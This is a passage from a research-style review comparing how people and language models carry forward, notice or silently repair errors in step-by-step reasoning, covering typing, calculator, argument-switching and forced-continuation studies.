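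Most people also have good reason to trust a calculator more than their own half-finished working, which probably makes them less suspicious of its results. The wrong result was also usually the answer itself, so the students only had to copy it, whereas a model that carries 46 forward has to build further steps on it. The studies are therefore better evidence that using a result and detecting an error in it can vary separately than of how often people would miss a wrong number in their notes.

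### Noticing an error without reporting it

In Study 1, students showed suspicion 28 times on the two problems, but only four students reported any at the end. When a student saw 60, entered 52 and never mentioned it, the same behavior in a model would count as a silent recovery. Students weren't asked about the calculator in the feedback box, so their silence there is poor evidence that they noticed nothing.

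In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) asked people about each response right after they made it. In their speeded inference task, the screen always showed four targets, such as a blue ball, a green ice cream, a red chair and a yellow bird. Two pictures then appeared above them. If one picture matched a target in both colour and category, that target was the right choice. If neither did, the right choice was the target that shared neither colour nor category with either picture. People had about two seconds to respond, and the limit changed with their accuracy to keep the task difficult.

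The 21 participants in the first study made errors on 18% of trials and recognised 69% of these errors. They recognised 87% of their errors on trials that called for the second rule, but 49% on trials that called for the first. They rated 98% of their correct responses as correct. A second study with 20 new participants found almost the same gap between the rules.

A plausible explanation is that people who overlook a match then apply the second rule correctly, so nothing feels wrong even though it is the wrong rule for that trial. They are like someone who carries out a mistaken method correctly. On trials with no match, a wrong response is more likely to be a hasty one that they recognise as wrong a moment later.

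The study also measured how much people slowed down after an error, which psychologists call post-error slowing. This measure doesn't depend on what the person reports. People took 1,476 milliseconds on average to respond after an error and 1,446 after a correct response. But they slowed about as much after errors they hadn't recognised (1,485) as after those they had (1,465).

People may slow down after an error because they register it without becoming aware of it. Or the slowing may be a side effect of whatever made the trial hard. Extra caution should have raised their accuracy after an error, but it was slightly lower than usual. Either way, we can't conclude from a pause that someone knows about an error, or from the lack of a report that it had no effect on them. The same applies to models that write more after an inserted mistake without mentioning it.

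### Finding an error and repairing it

Knowing that something is wrong is also different from being able to fix it. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three faulty arguments to 16 students at a selective high school in Shanghai. Eight came from a class for students who excelled at mathematics, and eight had average ability for the school. All thought aloud, with no time limit.

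One argument "proved" that 5 is greater than 16 by multiplying two inequalities together, which isn't valid here because one of them involves negative numbers. The conclusion is obviously false, so every student could tell there was an error somewhere. All eight strong students found the error, but only two of the average students did.

Another argument looked for the smallest value of 1/x + 2/y when x and y are positive and add up to 1. It combined two true statements:

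x + y ≥ 2√(xy)

1/x + 2/y ≥ 2√(2/(xy))

Together these imply that 1/x + 2/y can't be less than 4√2, or about 5.66. That is true, but the expression never gets that low, because the two sides of the first line are equal only when x = y and those of the second only when y = 2x, and these can't both hold. The real minimum is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. All the strong students found this error and then gave a correct solution. Five of the average students found it, but only two gave a correct solution.

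So some students read the argument closely enough to find its mistakes and still didn't reach the right answer. The formula u(1 − d) doesn't allow for such cases, and an experimenter who scores only the answer will record that these students missed the mistakes. The groups were small, and the strong group was all boys, most of them prizewinners in a national competition, so the exact counts shouldn't carry much weight.

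### Errors over several steps

In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman studied reasoning that required people to chain several steps together. Participants learned how five coloured lights on a machine were connected in a row. Each pair of neighbouring lights was either always in the same state or always in opposite states. During training, people saw only neighbouring pairs, and they had to predict these almost perfectly before moving on. Then they had to predict one light from any other, up to four steps away. They couldn't take notes, and half of them had only five seconds for each prediction.

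Prystawski and Goodman found that time pressure made people less accurate at predicting both neighbouring and distant lights, with a slightly larger drop, if anything, for neighbouring ones. They had expected people to give up reasoning step by step and guess, which would have hurt predictions about distant lights most. The results looked more like people going through the same steps with a higher chance of error at each one.

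If that chance is p and there are n steps, the prediction is right whenever the number of errors is even, because a second error flips the light back to its correct state. This gives

chance of a right answer = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) ÷ 2

| Chance of error at each step | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 53% | 51% |

In the bottom row, errors would have cancelled out in just over half of the right answers after four steps, as some did in the traces that Puduppully and colleagues checked.

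The two groups seem to have relied on their steps in much the same way, yet more errors reached the answer under time pressure. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to missed deadlines, since late predictions counted as wrong at every distance. The evidence for chaining is also modest. People were less accurate over three or four steps than over two, but the difference was barely significant, and they weren't significantly slower.

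### Could people be estimating instead?

All this suggests that people carry some errors forward and catch others while using their working, so how often errors get through doesn't by itself measure whether the working is used. One objection is that people may have another way to reach the answer. Someone who rejects 114 as the grandmother's age must already have had a rough idea of her age. If people can estimate the answer without their working, perhaps they catch errors only when they didn't need the working, just as a model might solve the question afresh.

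This is probably right for some of the students with the faulty calculator. Anyone who saw 60 and entered 52 must have got that number from somewhere else, most likely by subtracting in their head or on paper. LaCour and colleagues counted overriding and rechecking together, so we can't tell how many students did this. In Study 1, another 26 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator didn't run the whole subtraction on it.

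However, an estimate is usually precise enough to reject an answer but too rough to supply one. A student who sees that 6,766 ÷ 12 must be between 500 and 600 can reject 648, but still has to do the division to get 563.83. Someone who accepts the calculator's figure unless it looks wrong still depends on the calculator, because they would give a wrong answer if the figure were wrong and they forgot to compare it with their estimate. Estimating in this way raises the chance of catching an error, d, but doesn't change the dependence, u. It lowers u only if the person answers from the estimate, and then we would expect round numbers such as 560.

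Some evidence suggests that students don't estimate much. LaCour and colleagues cite research in which students almost never estimated before calculating, though those students were sixth-graders. In their own study, a four-second delay that gave students time to estimate had no significant effect on suspicion.

The best replies to the objection come from tasks where an estimate doesn't help. In the task with the lights, each light was equally likely to be on or off, and no shortcut beat guessing. Errors still carried through to people's answers, and more did under time pressure. In the problem of finding the minimum of 1/x + 2/y, the false answer, 5.66, is too close to the true one, 5.83, for a rough estimate to distinguish them, yet 13 of the 16 students found the error by reading the argument.

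However, each of these studies covers only half of the claim. The experiment with the lights recorded only final predictions, so it can't show how many errors people caught along the way. The students in Shanghai were looking for errors in someone else's argument and had no answer of their own that depended on it.

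## Whether an inserted mistake is treated like one's own

The students in Shanghai knew that someone else had written the arguments, and the students with the faulty calculator knew that a machine had produced the results. But in a forced continuation, the mistake appears in the model's own trace, after steps the model wrote, and nothing in the input indicates that someone else inserted it.

Inserted mistakes are evidence about ordinary reasoning only if the model treats them as it treats its own. If it relies less on inserted text than on its own, it will catch more of the inserted mistakes, and the experiment will underestimate how likely errors normally are to spread. If it relies more on inserted text, the experiment will overestimate that likelihood.

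### Typists and a computer that edits their words

In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists type single words and see the result on a screen. On 6% of trials, the computer put an error into a word that the typist had typed correctly. It also corrected about 45% of the typists' real errors, so the screen showed the right word even though the typist had hit a wrong key.

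Logan and Crump ran three experiments. In the first, people typed and answered questions at the end. In the second, they also judged after each word whether they had typed it correctly. In the third, the researchers told people in advance that the computer would insert and correct errors, and after each word people could call it correct, an error, an inserted error or a corrected error. The researchers also measured post-error slowing in all three experiments.

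| What happened | Keys pressed | Word on screen | Typist's usual report | Typing afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | wrong | wrong | error | slower |
| Real error that the computer corrected | wrong | right | correct | slower |
| Error that the computer inserted | right | wrong | error | no slower |

The typists' reports of errors matched what appeared on the screen, even though their typing slowed after they had actually pressed a wrong key. National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* says that the experimenters questioned the typists at the end, vaguely at first and then directly. Even when asked whether the computer had corrected some of their errors, about 20% of the typists had noticed nothing unusual. The warning in the third experiment helped people recognise inserted errors, but they still often took credit for words that the computer had corrected.

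Logan and Crump explain the results with a theory of two nested control loops, which Rieger and Bart (2016) summarise in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*. The outer loop turns text or thoughts into words and checks the screen for the right word. The inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and checks them by touch and by the feeling of the fingers moving. When the computer inserts an error, the outer loop detects a wrong word, but the inner loop detects no error because the fingers made the correct movements.

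Other findings fit this account. Rieger and Bart cite an experiment in which typists who could see neither the keyboard nor what they had typed still detected and corrected about 60% to 70% of their errors. Skilled typists also hit wrong keys with less force than right ones, which suggests some part of the system has begun to stop the movement before it is complete.

The typists accepted the blame for an inserted error, but their keystroke timing showed no reaction to it. The reports and the timing therefore support opposite conclusions about whether they treated the error as their own. The same could happen with a model, because what it writes about a mistake and what it does afterward are separate measurements.

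Typing differs from reasoning, though, because a typist already knows the right word, and a wrong letter in one word doesn't affect the next word. In the pens problem, nobody supplies the right total, and a wrong 46 can change every line after it. The experiments show that one person can respond to an error in two ways at once, but they don't measure how often people would build on a figure that someone had changed in their notes.

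### Repairs that typists don't report

In Logan's later version of the account, correcting a typing error takes a deliberate decision, because the outer loop has to issue the word again. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, found evidence against this. Their typists heard a word, had about two seconds to type it, and then said whether they had made an error. The instructions stressed that corrected errors still counted.

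Pressing backspace is a clear sign that a typist is trying to correct something, but typists reported no error on 19.2% of the trials with a backspace in the first study. In the second, Pinet and Nozari made the questions harder to misunderstand or to answer by accident, and the share was still 10.3%. The unreported repairs were also slightly faster, with the next letter coming 164 milliseconds after the backspace on average, compared with 182 milliseconds for reported repairs.

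Pinet and Nozari suggest that the typing system can replace a wrong letter with the next most active candidate before the typist attends to the error. They also considered whether typists had noticed the unreported repairs and then forgotten them. People tend to forget the middle of a list more than its ends, but unreported repairs weren't concentrated in the middle of words. This is only moderately convincing evidence against forgetting, since people may not forget actions the way they forget items on a list.

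Typists failed to report 23% of the attempts that ended in the right word and 11% of those that didn't. Logan and Crump's typists were similarly willing to take credit for any word that looked right on the screen. Whatever the explanation, the backspace shows that some part of the system had registered the error. Fixing a word without reporting an error is much like a silent recovery.

### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

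*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) is a closer comparison with written reasoning. In the study, 237 people worked on five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an argument for it. They then saw the problems again one at a time, with a reminder of their own answer alongside a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

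On the fourth problem, the reminder attributed to the person an answer they hadn't chosen, and the argument presented as another participant's was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers but only 41% of those for valid ones, so they weren't rejecting arguments indiscriminately.

A second experiment, with 174 people, asked for quick answers before the arguments, and showed that people mostly didn't find their errors while writing the arguments. Among those who later missed the switch, 20% changed a wrong answer to the key problem while justifying it, and 24% changed a right one. When their own argument came back as someone else's, the same people rejected it 58% of the time (69% when the answer was invalid and 43% when it was valid). They had already seen the problem twice by the time they finished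 their arguments, so just seeing it again doesn't explain the improvement very well.

These percentages exclude everyone who said afterward that they had noticed the switch, which was 53% of people in the first experiment and 46% in the second. Excluding them makes sense because someone who recognises an argument as their own can't show how they would judge it as a stranger's. But the rule probably also excluded some people who had missed the switch, since only 32% of those who claimed to have noticed it in the first experiment could say which of the five problems was affected.

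But the people who remained were more likely than the full sample to have been wrong, because in the first experiment 64% of those with the right answer said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those with a wrong one. This raises the overall rejection rate a little. If the group had contained the same share of right answers as the full sample, and the two rejection rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 53% instead of 56%.

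A more serious problem is that people who understand why their answer is right may be the most likely to recognise their own argument, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged it if they had believed it was someone else's. About a quarter of all participants in the first experiment both missed the switch and rejected their own argument.

Besides changing the supposed author, Trouche and colleagues also led people to believe that they had given a different answer, so rejecting the argument meant keeping that answer. Someone who always kept the answer in the reminder would have rejected every argument without reading any of them. This could account for much of the 56%, but not for the gap between valid and invalid arguments.

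The team's explanation is that people examine an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion. People who have just written an argument agree with it, so they let weak reasoning pass. This may also be why most of the students with the faulty calculator accepted results that they knew weren't theirs, since many had no answer of their own to compare them with. If this is right, the source of a mistake matters mainly because it affects whether the reader already accepts the conclusion.

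### The same mistake in the user's message and the model's reply

If models behaved the same way, they would overlook mistakes in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same wrong text either in the user's message or in the model's reply, then having the model continue. A chat model's input contains markers that show which parts came from the user and which from the model.

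In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the wrong answer is 3. The model explained at some length that the answer is 2 when the mistake was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the mistake was in its own reply.

Tsui calls the difference a self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

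For example, one model solved 55.6% of altered GSM8K problems when the mistake was in the user's message and 36.3% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot score was 1 − 0.363 ÷ 0.556, or about 0.35. A score of 0 means a model did equally well in both cases, and a score of 1 means it never recovered from mistakes in its own reply.

Across 14 open models not trained as reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The tests included trivial questions, school word problems, and harder mathematics with errors taken from real model output. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would lower the average to roughly 7%. So the models could correct many mistakes that they normally left alone.

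Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. One with 70 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved 91.6% of the altered GSM8K problems when the mistake was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Tsui attributes the difference between reasoning models and other models to training data. In several widely used collections of ordinary training examples, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections written by reasoning models the medians are 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples from a collection written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of these examples weren't about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical mistakes, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

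This complicates comparisons between older and newer models. If GPT-3.5, for example, tended not to contradict its own text, mistakes would have carried through to its answers more often for a reason unrelated to how much it needed the trace. A reasoning model could need its trace just as much and still show a lower rate of error propagation, because it learned in training to go back and check.

The 64.5% figure probably doesn't apply to mistakes in the middle of a trace. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 invites a reply, but a model's turn that already contains "The answer is 3" may look finished, so the most likely continuation is to stop. In forced continuation, the trace is unfinished and the model has to write more, which gives it further chances to correct the mistake. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the author of the mistake from its place in the conversation,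 and limits the claim to the effect of the conversational role.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) models mathematically how a small disturbance inside the network changes from one token to the next, and argues that the blind spot appears exactly when disturbances don't die away. This explanation has serious problems. It treats the user's mistake as text and the model's own mistake as a disturbance in its internal activity, but in Tsui's experiment both are text in the input. It also implies that training on examples can't teach a model to correct itself, which is hard to reconcile with the 76% reduction Tsui got from such training.

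### Whether models notice that a trace has changed

A model might treat inserted text differently if it realised that someone had interfered. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could detect such changes. They altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The questions came from graduate-level science, a broad set of exam subjects and a mathematics competition.

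In one condition, the model received a complete trace and then judged whether anyone had changed it. In the other, it received the first half of a trace, continued the reasoning, and had to point out anything that looked altered. The team warned the models that someone might have edited the trace. Without this warning, the models didn't comment even on traces that were missing their last half or came from a different model.

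With the warning, most results were only modestly better than guessing, and many weren't significantly better. On the science and exam questions, the models mostly couldn't tell that the second half of a trace was missing. They also had trouble recognising that another model had written the whole trace. Judging during the reasoning was usually no easier than judging afterward, and sometimes harder.

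The models did best when Napa and colleagues inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest into an unrelated problem. When the inserted sentence was about the problem but didn't follow from the steps before it, accuracy fell well below 50%. In a further test on complete traces, the team told the models what kind of change had been made and asked them to locate it. On the exam questions, the models found the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they almost never found a paraphrased step or the place where a step was missing.

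If models had special knowledge of how they reason, they should be better at finding changes in their own traces than in another model's. Napa and colleagues found no significant difference on the exam questions. They conclude that the models look for anything odd in the text and don't use such knowledge.

The models seldom realised that text in their traces came from elsewhere, so in experiments that insert mistakes, it's unlikely that models usually disregard the mistake because they suspect an experimenter. The strongest commercial models might notice more often, but the team couldn't test them because their developers don't let outsiders write part of a trace.

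But none of these changes was designed to insert a wrong calculation into the trace, and a model can detect a wrong step without identifying who wrote it. For example, the model that flagged von Recum and colleagues' false rule about multiplying by 9 could do so without detecting interference. In one of Napa and colleagues' examples, however, Qwen3-235B detected that a trace had mixed up the labels of the answer options and treated the error as a sign that someone had altered the text.

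### Mistakes the model made itself

The most direct evidence on whether authorship matters would come from mistakes that models make on their own. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own output and showed them to the same models as if they came from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to correct the errors they caught, but had let them stand in their own output. They may have been unable to recognise the rest in anyone's work.

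This figure and the 64.5% measure different things, but together they suggest that inserted mistakes are unusually easy to catch. An experimenter who changes 36 to 46 introduces an error that the model would rarely make. The model's own errors occur where its knowledge or method is weak, and the same weakness is likely to affect its checking.

Theron's experiments with stated confidence gave evidence that doubt in a trace makes models reconsider. Theron also recorded what four smaller models did when they made mistakes of their own. Each model worked on problems it had solved in some attempts but not others, so it was capable of reaching the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each trace with a reference solution to locate the first wrong step. Theron checked 30 traces by hand and found that it had located the step correctly in 28.

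The four models gave almost no sign of detecting the first wrong step in a trace. After that step, their average confidence in it was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Their confidence that everything so far was right fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of first errors in Llama-3.1-8B and at 1.6% or fewer in the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in different traces, the ratings were little or no better than chance at distinguishing traces that had gone wrong from traces that hadn't. Of 2,017 traces with an error, 231 (about 11%) still ended in the right answer.

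Theron concludes that these models fail to correct themselves mainly because they don't detect their errors, not because they can't repair them. The evidence for poor detection is strong, at least when measured by stated confidence, but the evidence that the models can repair their errors is weaker. In one condition, Theron added a sentence after the wrong step saying that it probably contained an error. The models then reached the right answer in 13% to 43% of continuations, compared with 3% to 21% without the added sentence. So they still failed more often than not when told which step was probably wrong.

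Theron considers three reasons why the models' confidence stayed high:

- Having written a step, the model may tend to continue as if it were right.
- It may be unable to judge the step at all.
- It may register some doubt internally that doesn't show up in a stated percentage.

To separate the first two, Theron suggests showing models their own steps in a fresh prompt. Tsui's experiment with models' own errors comes close to this. If commitment to their own text were the main obstacle, the models should have caught many more of these errors once they appeared to be the user's. They caught at most about a tenth, so the larger part of the problem is probably that they can't judge the step. But Tsui used different models and problems, and the comparison can't rule out that commitment has a substantial effect in Theron's.

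The people in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues had an easier task than Tsui's models, because the false reminder had given them the valid answer and they only had to keep it, while the models had to work out the right answer themselves. So although these people rejected about two thirds of their own arguments for invalid answers, people may not be as much better at this as that suggests.

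### What a model has instead of keystrokes

Typists can feel what their fingers did, and changing the screen doesn't alter that. A model that continues from an edited trace has no such separate record of what it wrote, so the dissociation that Logan and Crump found can't occur in the same form.

When the model processes "3 × 12 =", it presumably gives 36 a high probability, just as it would if it were writing the line. The calculations at later tokens can draw on this earlier activity, so the model could in principle compare the 46 in the text with what it would have written. Rieger and Bart describe something similar in typists, who may sense an error by comparing the movement they intended with the one they are about to make.

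How unlikely a model considered a token is a poor guide to who wrote it. Programs usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a model's own traces also contain tokens it considered unlikely. An unexpected 46 might be an experimenter's edit or the program's random choice, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two. The results of Napa and colleagues suggest that models make little use of such clues to detect interference anyway.

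A conflict with the model's prediction could be a much better guide to whether a step is wrong, but only for some errors. If the model predicted 36 and the program happened to pick 46, the mistake conflicts with the prediction in the same way as an inserted one. If the model subtracts where it should add because it has misinterpreted the problem, the wrong step is the one it predicted, so there is no conflict. This resembles the difference between a slip and a mistaken method in people.

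Inserted mistakes therefore best resemble the errors a model makes by chance in sampling, and not those it would make again. A high rate of recovery from altered numbers may be poor evidence of how often a model would recover from a misunderstanding.

Experimenters could test this on problems that a model solves only some of the time, by taking a wrong step from a failed attempt and inserting it at the same point in a successful one. Macar and colleagues did something similar when they replaced sentences with ones sampled from the model itself. If the model's own mistakes carried through to the final answer more often than altered numbers in the same lines, and both kinds of error had equally large effects on the correct result, it would mean that the usual inserted mistakes are too easy to catch.

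## Whether the difficulty of the task decides if errors are carried forward

How easily a model catches a mistake probably depends on the problem as well as on who wrote the mistake. The students with the faulty calculator accepted the wrong result more often in the division than in the subtraction. Jia and Mu make the stronger claim that difficulty decides whether a model's trace affects its answer at all. They think the trace has no effect on easy tasks, but that on hard tasks the model follows it even when it is wrong.

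### From school problems to hard reasoning

Jia and Mu worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024. They gave it school word problems from GSM8K, exam questions from MMLU, and tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which includes logic puzzles, long arithmetic expressions and judgments about language. Of 11,390 questions, they kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly in at least three steps. They then altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each trace, deleted everything after it and used forced continuation.

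On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. On the other two sets, they inserted false statements, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, a reason to rule out the right option, or a reversed conclusion. This gave 21,238 continuations:

| Tasks | Accuracy before any change | Error propagation | Explicit correction | Silent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
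| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

Error propagation was about ten times as common on BBH as on GSM8K, but the mistakes were also of different kinds. MMLU and BBH allow a fairer comparison because the same five kinds of false statement were used on both. For each kind, the rate of wrong answers was 12 to 24 percentage points higher on BBH than on MMLU. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to about 52% in college mathematics.

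Early mistakes propagated more than late ones. Error propagation was 33.5% for changes a quarter of the way through and 22.5% for changes three quarters of the way through, partly because more steps can build on an early mistake.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The split between silent recovery and explicit correction in the table is much less certain than the rate of error propagation. Jia and Mu relied mostly on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to make the split in unclear cases. Its instructions were to count a continuation as a correction if the continuation calculated with the right value, even when the text never mentioned a mistake.

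In one trace, the inserted step claimed that "not(True)" evaluates to True, and Gemma went on to use False without comment. Under Claude's instructions this counted as a correction, but human annotators called it silent recovery. Cases like this help explain why the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four versions of the instructions. The annotators also reclassified 86 of the 119 corrections in their sample as silent, so the figures of 36.3% and 21.7% in the table are probably too high. The best version of the instructions matched the annotators' labels in 84% of cases, compared with 63% for the version used for the table.

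The number of propagated errors stayed fixed only because Jia and Mu left those continuations out when they varied the instructions, so its stability can't show that the labels are right. The annotators checked 35 BBH continuations labelled as error propagation and found that 14 were mislabelled because they had reached the right answer. The scoring program had usually read a stray letter "A" in the text as Gemma's choice.

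In a random sample of about 25 continuations from each set, the annotators' rate of error propagation was 24% on BBH, where the original labels gave 44%, and 15% on MMLU. With samples this small, the nine-point difference between the annotators' rates on BBH and MMLU could easily be chance. The scoring problem affects tasks whose answers are words or option letters, which probably include some of the BBH tasks with the highest rates, such as naming geometric shapes (96.8%). It shouldn't affect arithmetic, where the program compares numbers.

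### Separating the task from the kind of mistake

To find out whether the task or the kind of mistake caused the differences, Jia and Mu added the missing combinations. They inserted false statements into GSM8K traces, for instance asserting a wrong total, and numerical mistakes into traces for BBH's multistep arithmetic. These are the resulting rates of error propagation:

| Mistake | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
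|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Harder problems increased error propagation by 61 points for numerical mistakes and 12 points for false statements. But on multistep arithmetic, the kind of mistake alone made a difference of 46 points. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical mistakes did slightly less harm than false statements, probably because a wrong number corrupts the working only when the task is itself arithmetic.

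The 16-fold rise for numerical mistakes is also somewhat exaggerated. Over three quarters of the numerical mistakes on GSM8K changed a sign rather than a number. If 5 + 3 = 8 becomes 5 − 3 = 8, the result is still 8, and a model that uses it in the next step will get the right answer. Changes to a number led to error propagation in 8.6% of cases on GSM8K, so the comparable rise is about sevenfold.

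The altered numbers may also have differed in how easy they were to restore. In the paper's example from GSM8K, the altered number comes from the question, so the model can copy it again. In a long arithmetic expression, many of the numbers in the trace are new results that the model would have to recalculate. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered more often from miscopied numbers than from miscalculated ones, even on the same set of problems.

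Jia and Mu summarise their case with a regression on 28,584 continuations. It uses the difficulty of the task, the kind of mistake and the interaction between them to predict whether a continuation will go wrong. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the three factors' total reduction in deviance, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the outcomes. The kind of mistake accounted for 0.8% and the interaction for 0.4%.

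These shares make the kind of mistake look almost irrelevant, which the 46-point difference contradicts. There are several reasons for this:

- In the regression, the highest level of difficulty contains only numerical mistakes on multistep arithmetic. The regression therefore can't compare the two kinds of mistake at that level, and it credits the whole rise to difficulty.
- Numerical mistakes do less harm than false statements on GSM8K and more on multistep arithmetic, so their average effect is small.
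- The percentages are shares of what the regression explains. The published rates imply that this is only about 11% of the total deviance.

Difficulty still accounts for about 97% of the explained deviance when the regression is run in other ways. This is good evidence that the task mattered more than the kind of mistake across this collection, but the kind of mistake could still have a sizeable effect on a given task.

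### Needing a step and failing to see that it is wrong

Even a clean effect of difficulty would have two possible explanations. On a hard problem, the model may use the altered step more often (a higher u in the formula u(1 − d)), or it may detect the mistake less often (a lower d).

If Gemma always relied on the altered number, it must have caught 96% of the numerical mistakes on GSM8K and 35.5% on multistep arithmetic. If it caught the same share on both, it must have relied on the altered number about 16 times as often on multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu interpret their rates as evidence that Gemma ignores its trace on easy tasks, which requires something close to the second case, but the rates fit the first case equally well.

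They also varied the size of the mistake, which gives some evidence about whether Gemma detected it. Error propagation stayed between 5.9% and 8.6% on GSM8K, and between 64.5% and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic, whether they replaced a number n with n + 1, 2n or 2n + 3. Yee and colleagues found that models recovered far more often from large mistakes, but they added 101, whereas a 4 here becomes 5, 8 or 11. The flat rate on multistep arithmetic suggests that Gemma seldom checked the numbers. On GSM8K, the flat rate makes it more plausible that Gemma made little use of the written reasoning, though it may also have caught all three sizes of mistake equally well.

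Gemma had solved every one of these problems, but it might still have failed to recognise a wrong step, because solving a problem and judging a solution are different skills. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models were much worse at judging whether a faulty solution was correct than at solving the same problems from scratch. They had told the models not to solve the problem while judging, which ruled out the most obvious way to check.

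Detection rates also vary between tasks. In results collected by von Recum and colleagues, GPT-4 found the first mistake in a trace 62% of the time when the task was tracking swapped objects and 41% of the time when it was logical deduction. Gemma propagated errors 18.5% of the time on the first kind of task and 36% to 60% of the time on the second, depending on the number of objects to put in order. The models and mistakes differ, so this is only suggestive, but we'd expect this pattern if detection explained much of the gradient.

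Several measurements on the same questions would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Answering without a trace.** If Gemma can solve a problem at once, it may not have needed the altered step. If it can't, silent recovery must involve some new working.
- **Judging the altered step.** The experimenter shows Gemma the step and asks whether it is right. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) uses a test of this kind, with 200 wrong and 200 correct steps from problems that the model had shown it could solve.
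- **Pointing out the mistake.** If Gemma then recovers on hard arithmetic, the main obstacle was detection. If it still fails, it probably can't redo the step.
- **Training detection.** The self-play training in that paper made models better at finding wrong steps, especially on harder mathematics. If error propagation fell after such training while accuracy without a trace stayed the same, better detection would be the likely cause.

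### Right answers that were lucky

Jia and Mu selected questions by a single correct answer, and on multiple-choice questions a model can be right by luck. Suppose that Gemma either knows the answer to an MMLU question or guesses among the four options. For every three wrong guesses, we would expect one right guess, so

share of right answers that are lucky = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (3 × accuracy)

The table compares this estimate with the rate of error propagation in six subjects:

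| Subject | Accuracy | Estimated lucky share | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 3% | 7.5% |
| High-school biology | 88% | 5% | 13.9% |
| High-school chemistry | 69% | 15% | 30.6% |
| Econometrics | 52% | 31% | 34.0% |
| Formal logic | 48% | 36% | 40.7% |
| College mathematics | 36% | 59% | 52.2% |

The two columns rise together. The estimate is crude because some wrong answers come from misconceptions rather than guesses, which would mean fewer lucky answers. But it suggests that much of the gradient within MMLU, which Jia and Mu call their cleanest single piece of evidence, could come from questions that Gemma never really solved. If Gemma was guessing, an inserted sentence asserting that the answer is clearly B would easily change its answer, but this wouldn't show that the original trace had produced the original answer.

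Requiring Gemma to solve each question in, say, ten out of ten attempts would remove most of these cases. Rewording the step without changing its meaning would be another useful control. All seven kinds of alteration introduced mistakes, but an answer that Gemma only barely got right might change after any alteration. Luck is a less plausible explanation for multistep arithmetic, which has no answer options to choose from.

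### Models with different training

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on two other small models. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same gradient at higher rates, with error propagation of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. It was also less accurate than Gemma on all three, which fits the idea that error propagation depends on how hard a task is for the particular model.

The third model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, fits less well. It solved only 20.2% of the BBH questions, far fewer than Gemma, but propagated errors in only 16.8% of cases there and 2.7% on MMLU. Jia and Mu attribute these low rates to a habit of checking learned in training, and conclude that difficulty and training together determine the rate. Such a habit would raise d without necessarily changing u.

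The low rates may have another cause. Jia and Mu altered the numbered solution that the model wrote after its main reasoning had ended. If that reasoning was still in the input, the model could have copied the correct intermediate results from it. A mistake in the final write-up would then have been carried forward only if it overrode everything before it, a much harder condition to meet than in the test given to Gemma.

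Von Recum and colleagues altered the main reasoning, and their reasoning models still mostly recovered. Their logic problems also came from BBH and included formal fallacies, a task on which Gemma carried errors forward 87% of the time. However, they used only problems that all nine of their models had solved, so their problems were probably easier.

Training also affects how often models recover from their own mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from at least one failure in the trace to reach the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models did on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, such as visual puzzles. The two groups recovered about equally often on benchmarks that mix different skills.

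### Different changes to the same kind of problem

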